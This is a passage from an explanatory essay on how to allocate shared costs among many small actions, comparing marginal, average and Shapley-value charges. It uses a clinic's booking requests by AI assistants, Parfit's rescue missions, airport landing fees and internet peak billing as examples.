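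The argument also assumes that the number of purchases is independent of how production would respond to them. A seller who deliberately keeps thresholds away from expected demand violates this assumption. Hedden thinks this is unlikely for chicken, because no single producer controls the world's supply. But a clinic manager does control the clinic's rota. If the manager brings in extra staff whenever a busy day is coming, the threshold will usually be above demand on both quiet and busy days. An assistant that knew this could expect a low marginal cost without knowing the threshold or the demand on a given day.

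### The clinic with a forecast

The clinic's threshold curve lets us compare expected marginal cost with the expected average share, which is the equal share of the total cost that this request would receive, averaged over the same forecast. Suppose that the number of requests from other people follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If its mean is μ, the probability of exactly 80 other requests is approximately the height of the normal curve at 80:

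P(80) ≈ e^(−(80 − μ)²/200) / (10√(2π)).

Multiplying by 100 minutes gives the expected marginal cost. If m others send requests, the clinic crosses the threshold only when m is at least 80, and m + 1 requests then share the cost. The expected average share is therefore the sum of P(m) × 100/(m + 1) over all m from 80 upwards.

| Mean number of other requests | Chance of exactly 80 | Expected marginal cost, in minutes | Chance of 80 or more | Expected average share, in minutes |
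|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.004% | 0.00005 |
| 60 | 0.54% | 0.54 | 2.6% | 0.03 |
| 80 | 4.0% | 3.99 | 52% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.54% | 0.54 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 120 | 0.001% | 0.001 | over 99.99% | 0.83 |

The expected marginal cost is the same for means of 60 and 100 because both are 20 requests from the threshold. The average share differs because it depends on which side of the threshold the day's total is likely to fall. Callers usually lose nothing when the mean is 60, so each request's share is usually zero, but with a mean of 100 they nearly always lose 100 minutes, or about one minute per request.

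When the mean is 60, the expected marginal cost is about 18 times the average share. The clinic rarely crosses the threshold, but when it does, it is often by a single request. About 21 percent of days with at least 80 other requests have exactly 80. On those days the marginal rule assigns this request the full 100 minutes, whereas the average rule divides them among 81 requests.

At a mean of 120, the average share is more than 600 times the expected marginal cost. The clinic almost always crosses the threshold by a wide margin, so one request is very unlikely to be pivotal.

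The two figures are equal when a request's chance of being pivotal, given that the clinic crosses the threshold, is about 1 in n, where n is the number of requests sharing the cost. Kagan's premises also make the figures equal, because under them every total is equally likely. Suppose the clinic lost another 100 minutes of callers' time at the 181st request, the 281st and so on, and an assistant considered each of 100 consecutive totals equally likely. Its request would then have a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal and an expected marginal cost of one minute. The clinic actually has only one threshold, so the two figures may differ even if the assistant's forecast is very vague.

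Parity fails here too. With a mean of 60, the next request has an expected marginal cost of 0.54 minutes. If 20 extra requests arrived before it, that would rise to 3.99 minutes, more than seven times as high. The uncertainty argument doesn't help either, because for N = 100 and b = 1, the tightness of the forecast is almost exactly 1, and the lower bound is zero or negative at every mean in the table.

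These differences can change what an assistant should do. Checking for an earlier appointment is worth half a minute to the user. At a mean of 60, the check passes under the average rule but narrowly fails under the expected marginal rule, while at a mean of 120 it passes only under the expected marginal rule. A booking worth 1.5 minutes passes under the average rule throughout, but at a mean of 80 its expected marginal cost is more than twice its value.

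### What an assistant can see that a shopper can't

Kagan imagines a shopper who knows that the butcher orders another crate at every multiple of 25 chickens sold, and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. One more purchase would bring the total to 67 and trigger no new order, so Kagan accepts that its expected harm is zero.

Real shoppers do not get such calls. McMullen and Halteman note that shoppers know little about how close their own shop is to a threshold, and even less about the rest of the supply chain. An assistant may know more, because the service it uses can publish its load or the number of places left. If the clinic offers 110 appointments a day, every request is a booking, and the page shows 32 free, the assistant can infer that 78 bookings have already come in.

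By Kagan's reasoning, what matters is the day's total, not the number of bookings so far. If it is still morning and about 30 more people will book, the clinic will almost certainly cross the threshold anyway, so the expected marginal cost is practically zero. If the clinic is about to close and the assistant expects two more bookings on average, arriving independently, the chance of exactly two is about 27 percent. The expected marginal cost is then 27 minutes, assuming callers still lose 100 minutes when the threshold is crossed so late in the day. An equal share among 81 bookings would be only 1.2 minutes. If the page shows 29 or fewer free appointments, the clinic has already crossed the threshold, and the marginal cost is zero at any hour.

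Better information therefore tends to lower the estimate from the average towards zero, but occasionally raises it far above the average. Hedden describes the same pattern for shoppers, for whom learning more about thresholds and demand will probably lower the expected effect of a purchase, except in the rare case where the total is at a threshold.

With a mean of 100 and no other information, the expected marginal cost is 0.54 minutes. An assistant that could learn the exact number of other requests in advance would put the cost at 100 minutes on 0.54 percent of days and at zero on the rest, which also averages 0.54 minutes. But it could then skip the booking on the 100-minute days. For a booking worth 1.5 minutes, this would raise the average net benefit from 0.96 to 1.49 minutes.

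Response times can provide similar information about congestion. In the single-server queue, the total delay a request causes other people equals μW² − W, where μ is now the number of requests the server can process per second and W is the average time a request spends in the system. If an assistant knows the server can process 100 requests a second and sees an average response time of 0.1 seconds, it can calculate that each request delays others by about 0.9 seconds in total. It would need to average many response times, because a single response may be slow or fast by chance.

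Rate-limit headers are less useful. These lines in a server's reply typically state how many more requests a client may send in the current period. They usually describe that client's own allowance, so an assistant with 900 of its 1,000 requests left has learned little about how much load other clients are putting on the server.

An assistant also has to judge how far to trust its forecast. With a mean of 100 other requests, reducing the standard deviation from 10 to 5 cuts the expected marginal cost from 0.54 minutes to 0.003. The assistant can book with little concern for callers if the smaller standard deviation reflects better data, but if it reflects overconfidence, the assistant will treat an expected cost of about half a minute as negligible.

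## Average cost: an equal share of the total

An assistant using the average rule doesn't need to forecast thresholds. If the clinic publishes yesterday's total cost to other people and the number of requests it received, the assistant can divide the cost by the number of requests.

When requests differ in size, the average also depends on what is counted. If request i has size s, and all the sizes add up to S, its charge is C × s/S. Counting every request as size 1 gives the ordinary average, C(n)/n. Size can also be measured in bytes, minutes or tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. For example, an electricity bill split among model queries in proportion to their tokens is an average charge. Another variant divides the total equally among users, then divides each user's share among that user's requests.

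Suppose the clinic's 100 requests come from 50 users and take up 100 minutes of other people's time. Ninety of the requests are bookings of 100 words each, and ten are symptom descriptions of 1,100 words each, so staff receive a total of 20,000 words. An equal share is then 1 minute per request, 0.005 minutes per word or 2 minutes per user.

| Request | Charged per request | Charged per word | Charged per user |
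|---|---|---|---|
| A booking, its user's only request | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A booking, one of ten from the same user | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A description of symptoms, its user's only request | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |

A booking's share ranges from 0.2 to 2 minutes, depending on whether the clinic divides the same total among requests, words or users. If a booking is worth 1.5 minutes to someone who makes no other request, it is worth more than its share when the clinic divides by request or by word, but less when it divides by user.

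The best unit is the one the cost depends on most. Dividing by words makes sense if staff spend most of their time reading, and dividing by requests makes sense if they spend it checking the diary. A poorly chosen unit gives people a reason to rearrange their requests without reducing the work. For example, an assistant can save its user money by packing several questions into one long message if the clinic charges per request, and two people can nearly halve their bill by sharing an account if it charges per user.

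### The case for equal shares

Whatever the unit, the shares add up to the total. A clinic that wants to recover 100 minutes of cost can charge these shares without adjusting them, whereas marginal charges would recover 199 minutes under congestion and nothing on a 100-request threshold day. The clinic also doesn't have to reveal its capacity, its rota or who else sent requests. If people have lost time, the charges can't all be zero, so the assistants can't each conclude that their own request was harmless.

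The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended a similar division for harms too small to notice. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) quotes his example of 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's bowl of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can detect the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

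The example shows that tiny harms count, but it doesn't favour the average rule over the marginal one. A bandit who stayed at home would leave one bean in each of the 100 bowls, which adds up to a whole lunch, so each bandit's share of the harm equals the difference that bandit makes. Glover also restricted the principle to harms that come in degrees. He distinguished these from cases like voting, where nothing changes until the count passes a definite number, as with the clinic's threshold.

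### Parfit's two rescue missions

Parfit gave the name "share-of-the-total view" to the idea that each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. He used two imaginary rescues to argue that following this idea leads people to make bad choices.

In the First Rescue Mission, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. Four other people are available, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten lives alone. If you join, five people save a hundred lives. On the share view, each person counts as saving 20, which is more than ten, so you should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so joining saves nobody and leaves ten people to die.

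In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred lives are again at stake, but they can be saved only if you and three others all take part. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. On the share view, each of the four rescuers is credited with 25 lives. Since 25 is less than 50, you should save the fifty, which leaves the hundred to die.

The share is wrong in the first case because it includes lives that the others would have saved anyway. In the second, it leaves out most of the lives that depend on your joining. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, recommends comparing the total lives saved, which are 110 against 100 in the first rescue and 100 against 50 in the second. Dividing these totals by the size of the group doesn't help with the choice.

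Parfit also considers repairing the share view in two steps. The first subtracts whatever your joining takes from other people's shares. When a fifth person steps onto the platform, the shares of the other four fall from 25 lives each to 20, a total loss of 20, so the newcomer's credit is 20 − 20 = 0. The second adds whatever your joining contributes to other people's shares. In the Second Rescue Mission, the other three go from saving nobody to saving 25 lives each, so your credit is 25 + 75 = 100.

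Both repaired figures are marginal effects, and each correction is the term (n−1)·[a(n) − a(n−1)] from the congestion formula. With the platform's numbers, the formula gives 20 + 4 × (20 − 25) = 0 for the fifth rescuer and 25 + 3 × (25 − 0) = 100 for each of the four. Parfit points out that this is no longer a share view, since each of the four rescuers now counts as saving the whole hundred.

### The same mistakes with a shared server

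An assistant could make both mistakes when it chooses where to send a request. Suppose a library catalogue runs on a main server and a backup. If the main server receives 50 requests in one minute, it switches to a slow mode that delays other people by a total of 100 seconds, however many more requests arrive.

Suppose 99 other requests are already going to the main server. One more would make 100, so its equal share of the delay would be 1 second. If the same request would delay other people by half a second on the backup, the average rule favours the backup. But the main server is already slow, and the request would not delay anyone further there. Like the fifth rescuer, the assistant has counted an effect that would happen without it, and so it delays other people by half a second needlessly.

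At another time, only 49 other requests are going to the main server, and the backup is busy, so a request to the backup would delay other people by 5 seconds. A request to the main server would trigger the slow mode and delay other people by 100 seconds, but the assistant's equal share of that delay would be 100/50 = 2 seconds. If the assistant follows the average rule, it therefore chooses the main server, counting only a fiftieth of a delay that depends entirely on its choice. A rescuer would make the same mistake by walking away from a team of four.

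### Contributory and marginal consequences

The legal scholar Donald Regan drew the same distinction in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), a few years before Parfit's book. He contrasts an act's "contributory consequences", its share of what a group brings about, with its "marginal consequences", the difference it makes. As Eggleston notes, Parfit's rejection of shares echoes Regan's.

Regan imagines 100 people who can produce a shared benefit if at least 60 of them take part. Anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit of good alone. Suppose the shared benefit is worth 110 units and everyone except one person, Jones, is already taking part. Jones's share from joining would be 1.1 units, so under the contributory approach Jones should join, even though the group already has 39 more people than it needs. If the benefit is instead worth 50 units and 59 others are taking part, Jones's share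 would be 50/60, or about 0.83 units. Jones should then stay out under the same approach, even though this loses the 50-unit benefit to gain 1 unit.

Peter Singer defended contributory consequences in 1972. If 80 people take part when 60 would be enough, no single person makes a difference, so on the marginal approach the benefit seems unconnected with what anyone did. Regan replies that it is still connected with what they all did together. If anything, the benefit has too many explanations, because any 60 of the participants could have produced it.

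Regan calls the question of how to divide up the consequences a "red herring" for someone deciding what to do. That person can list the available acts, work out how the world would go after each one and choose the act with the best result, all without dividing a benefit among the people who produced it.

Regan argues that marginal reasoning need not lead everyone to stay out, which a supporter of shares might still worry about. The argument has the same form as Kagan's about chickens. If every number of other participants from 0 to 99 is equally likely, Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal and securing the 110 units. The expected gain of 1.1 units is more than the 1 unit available elsewhere, so Jones should join. As with the chickens, a more precise forecast could change the answer.

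Choosing the action with the largest share can even break up a good arrangement. In another of Regan's examples, 60 people produce a benefit worth 100 units and the remaining 40 produce a different one worth 50, and each group needs all its members. Penelope belongs to the group of 40, where her share is 1.25 units. Moving to the other group would raise her share to 100/61, or about 1.64 units, so under the contributory approach she should move. But the larger benefit would not grow, and the smaller one would disappear. Under the marginal approach she should stay, because moving would lose 50 units.

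### Bills and responsibility

These cases all concern someone deciding what to do. A supporter of equal shares can accept the verdicts and still use shares afterwards to assign responsibility or divide a bill.

An exchange over charity illustrates this reply. The philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a child from malaria, given that other people invented the net and the child's mother chose to use it. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) accuses Wenar of the error that Parfit exposed. The donor's choice made the difference between life and death, and so did the choices of several other people, so their credits may add up to more than one life. A reader answered that Wenar was discussing how to divide a fixed amount of credit, which is different from choosing where to give.

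The reader's distinction is sound, and Parfit's discussion allows for it. Parfit imagines being able to save either J's life or K's arm, knowing that someone else will save J if he doesn't. He says he should save K's arm, because only that would change what happens. But he grants that if he saved J instead, we would ordinarily say he had benefited J, so everyday talk about who did what doesn't always follow the marginal rule.

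Equal shares still aren't an obvious measure of responsibility, because someone has to decide who is included in the split. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person to deliver life-saving medicine with paying for a robot to deliver it. If only people count, the payer gets half the credit in the first case and all of it in the second, although the patient survives either way. Similarly, the cost of a booking made by an AI assistant could be assigned entirely to the user or split between the user and the company that runs the assistant.

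Courts do not always divide responsibility either. Eggleston cites a 1948 case in which two hunters fired at a quail and hit a third hunter. Only one of them may have caused the injury, but the court held each liable for all of it unless he could prove he had not caused it. A hundred minutes of waiting are much easier to divide than an injury, so equal shares are more plausible at the clinic.

The case for equal shares is strongest in billing, where the aim is to collect the total exactly once. A bill for last month can't change what anyone did then. But once people expect the same charge next month, they will consider it when deciding what to send, so the charge will act as a price.

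### Too much use of a busy service

Each driver on a congested road experiences the average delay, and so bears an average cost without being billed for it. Maerivoet and De Moor call this average cost pricing. People keep joining the road as long as the trip is worth more to them than their own time and expenses, so traffic ends up heavier than would be best for everyone together.

The clinic's congestion curve shows how much charging average cost can waste. Suppose every booking is worth 1.5 minutes to its user, plenty of people want one, and the clinic charges each user the average cost, converted into money. At n bookings, the charge is equivalent to n/100 minutes.

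| Bookings | Average charge | Marginal cost | Users' gain minus other people's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 56.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 2.99 | 0 |

The best number of bookings is 75. The next one would take 1.51 minutes from other people, slightly more than the user would gain. But that user would be charged only 0.76 minutes, so they book anyway, and so do others until the charge reaches 1.5 minutes at 150 bookings. By then users gain 225 minutes in total and other people lose 225, so the service produces no net benefit. A charge equal to the marginal cost, as in Pigou's toll, would stop bookings at 75.

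The charge recovers every minute of the cost, but it fails because it spreads the delay from each extra booking across everyone's bill instead of charging it to the person who made the booking.

### Too little use of an idle one

Fixed costs produce the opposite problem. On the shared fixed cost curve, staff spend 90 minutes reconciling records and six seconds on each request. Suppose 60 people want to make bookings worth 1.5 minutes each, and 40 want to check for earlier appointments, which is worth half a minute each. If all 100 go ahead, users gain 110 minutes and staff spend 100, so the day's net gain is 10 minutes.

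At the average charge of 1 minute, however, the 40 people who want to check for earlier appointments don't use the service. Their absence cuts the total cost by only 4 minutes, so the other 60 have to cover the remaining 96. The charge rises to 1.6 minutes per booking, which is more than a booking is worth, so they leave too. Nobody uses the service, even though it could have benefited its users by more than it cost other people.

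Charging only the marginal cost of 0.1 minutes would keep all 100 users but recover just 10 of the 100 minutes. Maerivoet and De Moor likewise leave construction out of a road's marginal cost because it arises only once, so a toll based on marginal cost may not pay for the road. The clinic would have to recover the other 90 minutes elsewhere or charge unequal amounts. For example, charging 1.4 minutes for a booking and 0.4 for a check would recover the whole cost and keep every user. But to set those prices, the clinic would need to know how much users value each kind of request, which it can't work out from the total cost and the number of requests.

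## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of arrival

Requests may also deserve unequal charges because they cause unequal costs. Each request could be charged the cost it adds when it arrives, but then the charge would depend on the order of arrival. *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs* (Aziz, Cahan et al., 2014) describes a delivery round with this problem. A lorry serves a shop at a distance of 100 from its depot, and then a second shop signs up, 5 further along the road. The round trip grows from 200 to 210, so the second shop would pay 10 while the first still paid 200. If they had signed up in the opposite order, the farther shop would pay 210 and the nearer one nothing.

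The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages the two results. The nearer shop pays (200 + 0)/2 = 100 and the farther one pays (10 + 210)/2 = 110.

### The formula and its four axioms

With n requests there are n! possible orders of arrival. The total cost may now depend on which requests arrive as well as how many, so write C(S) for the cost to other people if only the requests in the set S arrive. The Shapley value of request i is the sum, over every set S of other requests, of

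[s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [C(S and i) − C(S)],

where s is the number of requests in S. The second bracket is the cost that i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the requests in S come before i, since those s requests can arrive in s! orders and the ones after i in (n − s − 1)! orders.

The Shapley formula applies even if people don't actually arrive in a random order. In *Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) describes people who imagine signing up in a random order, each paying the extra cost of being included at that moment, and then calculate what they would pay on average.

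Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all of the following axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the charges add up to the total cost.
- **Symmetry:** two requests that would add the same cost to every group pay the same.
- **Null player:** a request that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two separate costs, such as staff time and computing, each request's charge is the sum of its charges for the two.

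The marginal rule violates efficiency because its charges need not add up to the total. Equal sharing charges even a request that adds no cost, which violates the null player axiom.

The proof breaks any cost function into simple pieces. In each piece, a fixed cost arises only if every request in some set R is present. Requests outside R add nothing to that cost, so they get no share of it. Requests inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Additivity then determines each request's total charge.

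Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only rule that recovers the total, treats like requests alike, and never raises a request's charge when the cost it adds to every group falls or stays the same, whatever happens to other requests. Unlike the average rule, it therefore can't charge an assistant more for making its messages easier to process just because other assistants' messages became longer.

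For identical requests, two of the axioms are enough to find the charge:

By symmetry, all n requests pay the same.
By efficiency, the n charges add up to C(n), so each request pays C(n)/n.

The Shapley value can therefore differ from the average cost only when requests differ. On the clinic's threshold curve, for example, each of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving 81st and adding 100 minutes, so its Shapley value is one minute. This is also the expected marginal cost for an assistant that considers every number of other requests from 0 to 99 equally likely. For identical requests, the random order has the same effect as the even spread of probabilities in Kagan's argument about chickens.

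### When the largest request sets the cost

Suppose a server processes three requests one at a time, and its operator must reserve enough memory for the largest. Request A needs 1 gigabyte, B needs 2 and C needs 6, and each gigabyte reserved delays the server's other users by one minute. The total delay is 6 minutes. The table shows how much delay each request adds in each order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
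|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 |

The average rule assigns 2 minutes to each request, which is six times A's Shapley value. The marginal rule assigns nothing to A or B, because C needs 6 gigabytes anyway. It assigns only 4 minutes to C, because B would still need 2 gigabytes without C. This leaves the time for the first 2 gigabytes unassigned.

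Additivity lets us get the Shapley values more quickly by sharing each layer of cost separately among the requests that need it. All three requests need the first gigabyte, so we assign a third of it to each. B and C need the second, so we assign half of it to each. Only C needs the other four, so we assign all four to C.

The same calculation works for airports, because the cost of building a runway depends mainly on the largest aircraft that uses it. In *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973), Littlechild and Owen showed that an existing proposal for setting landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. As Dobzinski and Ovadia explain in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, the rule first divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft among all users. It then divides the extra cost of serving the next size among everyone except users of the smallest aircraft,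 and so on up to the largest.

In *Aircraft Landing Fees*, Littlechild and Thompson (1977) applied such methods to Birmingham Airport in England. Young reproduces their figures for 1968–69, when 13,572 landings shared an annual runway cost of £117,676. The Shapley charge was £4.86 for a landing by a Fokker Friendship, the smallest type, and £162.24 for a Boeing 707, the largest. Only the 22 landings by 707s shared the last £2,236 of the runway cost, which accounts for about £102 of the charge for each.

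An equal share would have been £8.67 per landing. The marginal charge would have been zero for every landing, even one by a 707, because the other 21 landings by 707s would still have needed the same runway.

The same approach can help the clinic decide whether to divide its costs by request or by size. Suppose it receives 99 requests, one of them twice the size of the others, so that the total volume is still 100. Dividing by request would assign the large request 1.01 minutes, and dividing by size would assign it 2. Its Shapley share is 2 minutes on the proportional and congestion curves and 2.02 on the threshold curve, but only 1.11 with the shared fixed cost. In that case, each request is equally likely to arrive first and trigger the 90 minutes of reconciling records, so size affects only the small remaining cost.

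### A small request near a threshold

A small request can have a large Shapley value if its effect is large, but its value is zero if it has no effect in any group of requests. Suppose three requests put loads of 50, 49 and 1 on a server that fails at a load of 99 or more, and other people lose 60 minutes if it fails. The two large requests are enough to make the server fail, and adding the small one to any group never changes whether it fails. The large requests therefore have Shapley values of 30 minutes each, and the small one has a value of zero.

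If the server fails only at 100, all three requests are necessary. The last to arrive always causes the failure, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a 20-minute share. The small request's share is now a third of the total, although it makes up 1 percent of the load.

The marginal rule also assigns nothing to the small request in the first case, but it assigns the full 60 minutes to each large one. With a threshold of 100, it assigns 60 minutes to each of the three requests, or 180 in total. An equal split would assign each request 20 minutes in both cases, and a split by load would assign the small request 0.6 minutes.

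If the threshold is unknown and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the average Shapley shares are again proportional to load. The small request is assigned a third of the cost if the threshold is 1 or 100, a sixth if it is 50 or 51, and nothing otherwise. Its shares at those four thresholds add up to 1, so its average over all 100 is a hundredth of the cost, or 0.6 minutes. This follows from additivity, because the chance of failure for any group of requests is proportional to the group's total load when every threshold is equally likely.

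### Prices for very many tiny actions

When requests are tiny and numerous, the orders matter less. In a random order, the requests that arrive before any particular one are almost certain to contain nearly the same mix of types as the whole day's traffic. What varies is the fraction t of the traffic that has already arrived, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The Shapley value then becomes a price for each type, known as the Aumann-Shapley price:

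pᵢ = ∫₀¹ Fᵢ(tq) dt.

Here q lists the quantity of each type of request, F(q) is the total cost, and Fᵢ is the marginal cost of type i. The price is the average marginal cost as traffic grows from zero to its actual volume with the mix unchanged.

For example, suppose the clinic receives b bookings and c automatic confirmation messages. Staff spend time only on bookings, but they have to find each one in a list that also contains the confirmations, so each booking takes (b + c)/100 minutes. The total time is F = b(b + c)/100 minutes, which is 80 minutes for 80 bookings and 20 confirmations.

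The marginal cost of a booking is (2b + c)/100, or 1.8 minutes at full volume. It rises in a straight line from zero, so its average is 0.9 minutes. The marginal cost of a confirmation is b/100, which reaches 0.8 minutes and averages 0.4. Charging these averages recovers 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 = 80 minutes, which is the total. Charging the marginal costs at full volume would recover 160 minutes, and an equal split would be 0.8 minutes per action, whether a booking or a confirmation.

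The method was first applied to telephone calls, according to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009). In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) considered an organisation that buys a service in bulk and must recover the whole cost from many small users at fair rates. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) identify the organisation as Cornell University. A single call has little effect on a bulk contract, so it is hard to work out what the call costs by imagining its removal. In 1982, economists first justified the method without game theory by restating the axioms in terms of prices and cost functions.

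*Alternative Methods for Cost Allocation in Stochastic Service Systems*, by McLean and Sharkey, recommends both Shapley and Aumann-Shapley charges for users who queue for an organisation's computer centre. These charges can reflect differences between users, but they discourage crowding less than a marginal charge does. In the single-server queue that receives 99 identical requests a second and can serve 100, the Aumann-Shapley price of a request is the average wait of 1 second, while its marginal cost, including its own wait, is 100 seconds.

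### Internet bills set by peak use

Internet service providers often pay for traffic in a way that makes marginal charges almost useless. The network that carries their traffic measures the average rate in each five-minute window of the month, ignores the busiest 5 percent of windows (432 of the 8,640 in a 30-day month), and bills for the busiest one that remains. *TARDIS* (Clegg, Mykoniati and colleagues, 2014) points out that a little extra traffic changes the bill only in the window that sets the rate. Its marginal cost is zero in every other window, including the 432 busiest.

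Earlier researchers had used the Shapley value to divide such bills among users. The group of users who come before a given user varies with the random order, and a different window may set the bill for each group. Averaging over the orders therefore spreads the cost across many busy windows, much as an uncertain forecast smooths out a threshold.

Clegg and colleagues turned this into a price for each window. They add an imaginary user who sends a tiny amount of traffic in that window, and average that user's effect on the bill over random orders of arrival. Their system then moves flexible downloads to cheaper times or links. On traffic records from a large European provider and a Japanese academic network, it saved a lot of money even when little of the traffic could move. An assistant with a large download that can wait until morning could use the same kind of price to choose when to start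 it.

### How many sets to check

The formula requires the cost of every possible set of requests. Three requests form 8 sets, counting the empty one, but 100 requests form about 10³⁰. Aziz and colleagues found exact calculation impractical above about 15 delivery stops, because they also had to find the shortest route through the stops in each set. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Shapley values for such delivery routes within any constant factor.

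Sampling often works well. An analyst draws random orders, records what each request adds to the cost, and takes the average. About 1,000 orders gave a low error for the internet bills. But a request that is pivotal in 1 percent of all orders will be pivotal in about 10 of 1,000 sampled orders, give or take 3, so its estimated charge could easily be wrong by a third.

Another option is to group similar users. In *A Turvey-Shapley Value Method for Distribution Network Cost Allocation*, Azuatalam, Chapman and Verbič (2019) studied the cost of expanding an electricity network to meet peak demand. Exact calculation became too slow above about 25 households, so they grouped households by their contribution to the peak, calculated a Shapley value for each group, and divided it among the group's members. The error was small and shrank as the number of households grew.

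A shared server or clinic may not need these methods if its costs have a simple structure, as the runway's do. It is harder to know what other people would lose on days with very different traffic. For example, a clinic that has never received fewer than 90 requests in a day has little evidence about the cost of a day with 10.

### Who counts as a player

Someone also has to decide what counts as a single player. Young illustrates this with a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago for $540. Visiting New York alone would have cost $120, Boston alone $180 and Chicago alone $420. New York and Boston together would have cost $180, New York and Chicago $480, and Boston and Chicago $510. If the three sponsors are the players, the Shapley value charges New York $60, Boston $105 and Chicago $375.

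But if the mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, and each lecture is a player, then New York pays $52 for its lectures, Boston $123 and Chicago $365, even though the journey and the fares are the same. Young says only that the right choice of players depends on the context.

At the clinic, the choice of players could matter much more. Suppose 60 of the 100 requests come from one company's assistants and 40 from individual patients. If each request is a player, the company's requests are charged 60 minutes in total on the threshold curve. If the company is a single player, it triggers the cost only when at least 21 of the 40 patients come before it, which happens in 20 of its 41 possible positions. Its charge falls to 48.8 minutes, and each patient's rises from 1 minute to 1.28.

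A threshold of 50 instead of 81 would reverse the effect. The 40 patients could never cross it without the company, which would always cross it alone. If the company counted as a single player, the Shapley value would assign it all 100 minutes.

The charges can also give a group a reason to leave. Young tests the rule on slightly altered cost data for dams built by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, to serve navigation, flood control and power. The Shapley value would charge navigation and power a combined $380.1 million, although a project for those two purposes alone would cost $378.8 million. This can't happen if each participant adds less cost the more participants have already joined.

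### Covering the cost or serving the right people

The earlier clinic example shows why it is hard to recover a shared fixed cost without turning away people who should be served. The 60 bookings were worth 1.5 minutes each to users, and the 40 checks were worth half a minute each. Serving everyone cost 100 minutes and was worth 110 to users. Charges of 1.4 and 0.4 minutes would recover the cost, but only if the clinic could tell who valued the service more. If it had to ask, a patient with a booking could claim to value it at half a minute and be charged 0.4 instead of 1.4.

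*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) studies rules under which nobody can gain by lying about what a service is worth to them. Economists had already proved that no such rule can always recover the exact cost and always serve the group that produces the greatest net benefit. The paper compares the best rules that give up one of these aims, for services where the cost of adding a given user never rises as the group grows.

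To recover the exact cost, the clinic could offer everyone the service at their Shapley charge, remove those who decline, recalculate the charges for the rest, and repeat until everyone left accepts. No person or group can gain by lying. But a booking costs the clinic the same as a check, so each Shapley charge equals the average cost. Everyone would therefore leave, as they did under the average rule.

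To serve the right people, the clinic could instead charge each user the marginal cost, but someone else would then have to pay the fixed cost. Groups can also manipulate this rule by lying together.

Moulin and Shenker proved that, among rules that recover the exact cost and that no group can manipulate, the Shapley rule has the smallest worst-case loss of benefit. This justifies the rule without appealing to fairness, although the loss can still be large. Suppose a service costs 60 minutes however many people use it, and three people value it at 59, 29 and 19 minutes. Each person's charge is 20 minutes with three users, 30 with two and 60 with one, so the third person drops out, then the second, then the first. No one gets the service, although its combined value to them was 107 minutes and it would have cost 60.

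With 100 users, the loss can be nearly 4.2 times the fixed cost. Dobzinski and Ovadia note that the worst-case loss grows with the number of users in much the same way under every truthful rule that always covers the cost.

The theorem doesn't cover congestion, where each request adds more cost than the one before. Marginal charges then produce a surplus, and a Shapley charge leads to overuse. For identical bookings, the Shapley charge equals the average cost, so the clinic would again attract 150 bookings instead of 75.

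### Sharing credit and choosing what to do

In Parfit's rescue missions, the Shapley value leads to the same bad choice as equal shares, because the rescuers at each site are interchangeable. Much of the recent argument about whether this matters began with Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019), a post for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Sempere recommends the Shapley value over counterfactual impact, which is the marginal rule applied to benefits.

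In Sempere's main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would fail if either withdrew. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, although the total good rises from 15 to 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it is higher for the better outcome.

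The example shows that counterfactual impacts are a poor way to compare two joint plans, since they count the 15 units from P twice. It doesn't show that marginal reasoning leads the donors to P. If Alice expects Bob to support R, her $1,000 would achieve nothing through P but 10 units of good through Q, so she should choose Q. If she expects Bob to support P, she should support P too. Marginal reasoning can therefore keep the donors at either P or the better outcome, depending on what each expects the other to do.

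Critics of the post asked what Alice should do if Bob has already paid P. Her Shapley share of P would still be 7.5, less than the 10 she could produce through Q, but choosing Q would reduce the total from 15 to 10. Defenders replied that Bob's payment is now fixed, so Alice is the only player left. With one player, the Shapley value equals the marginal effect, and she should support P.

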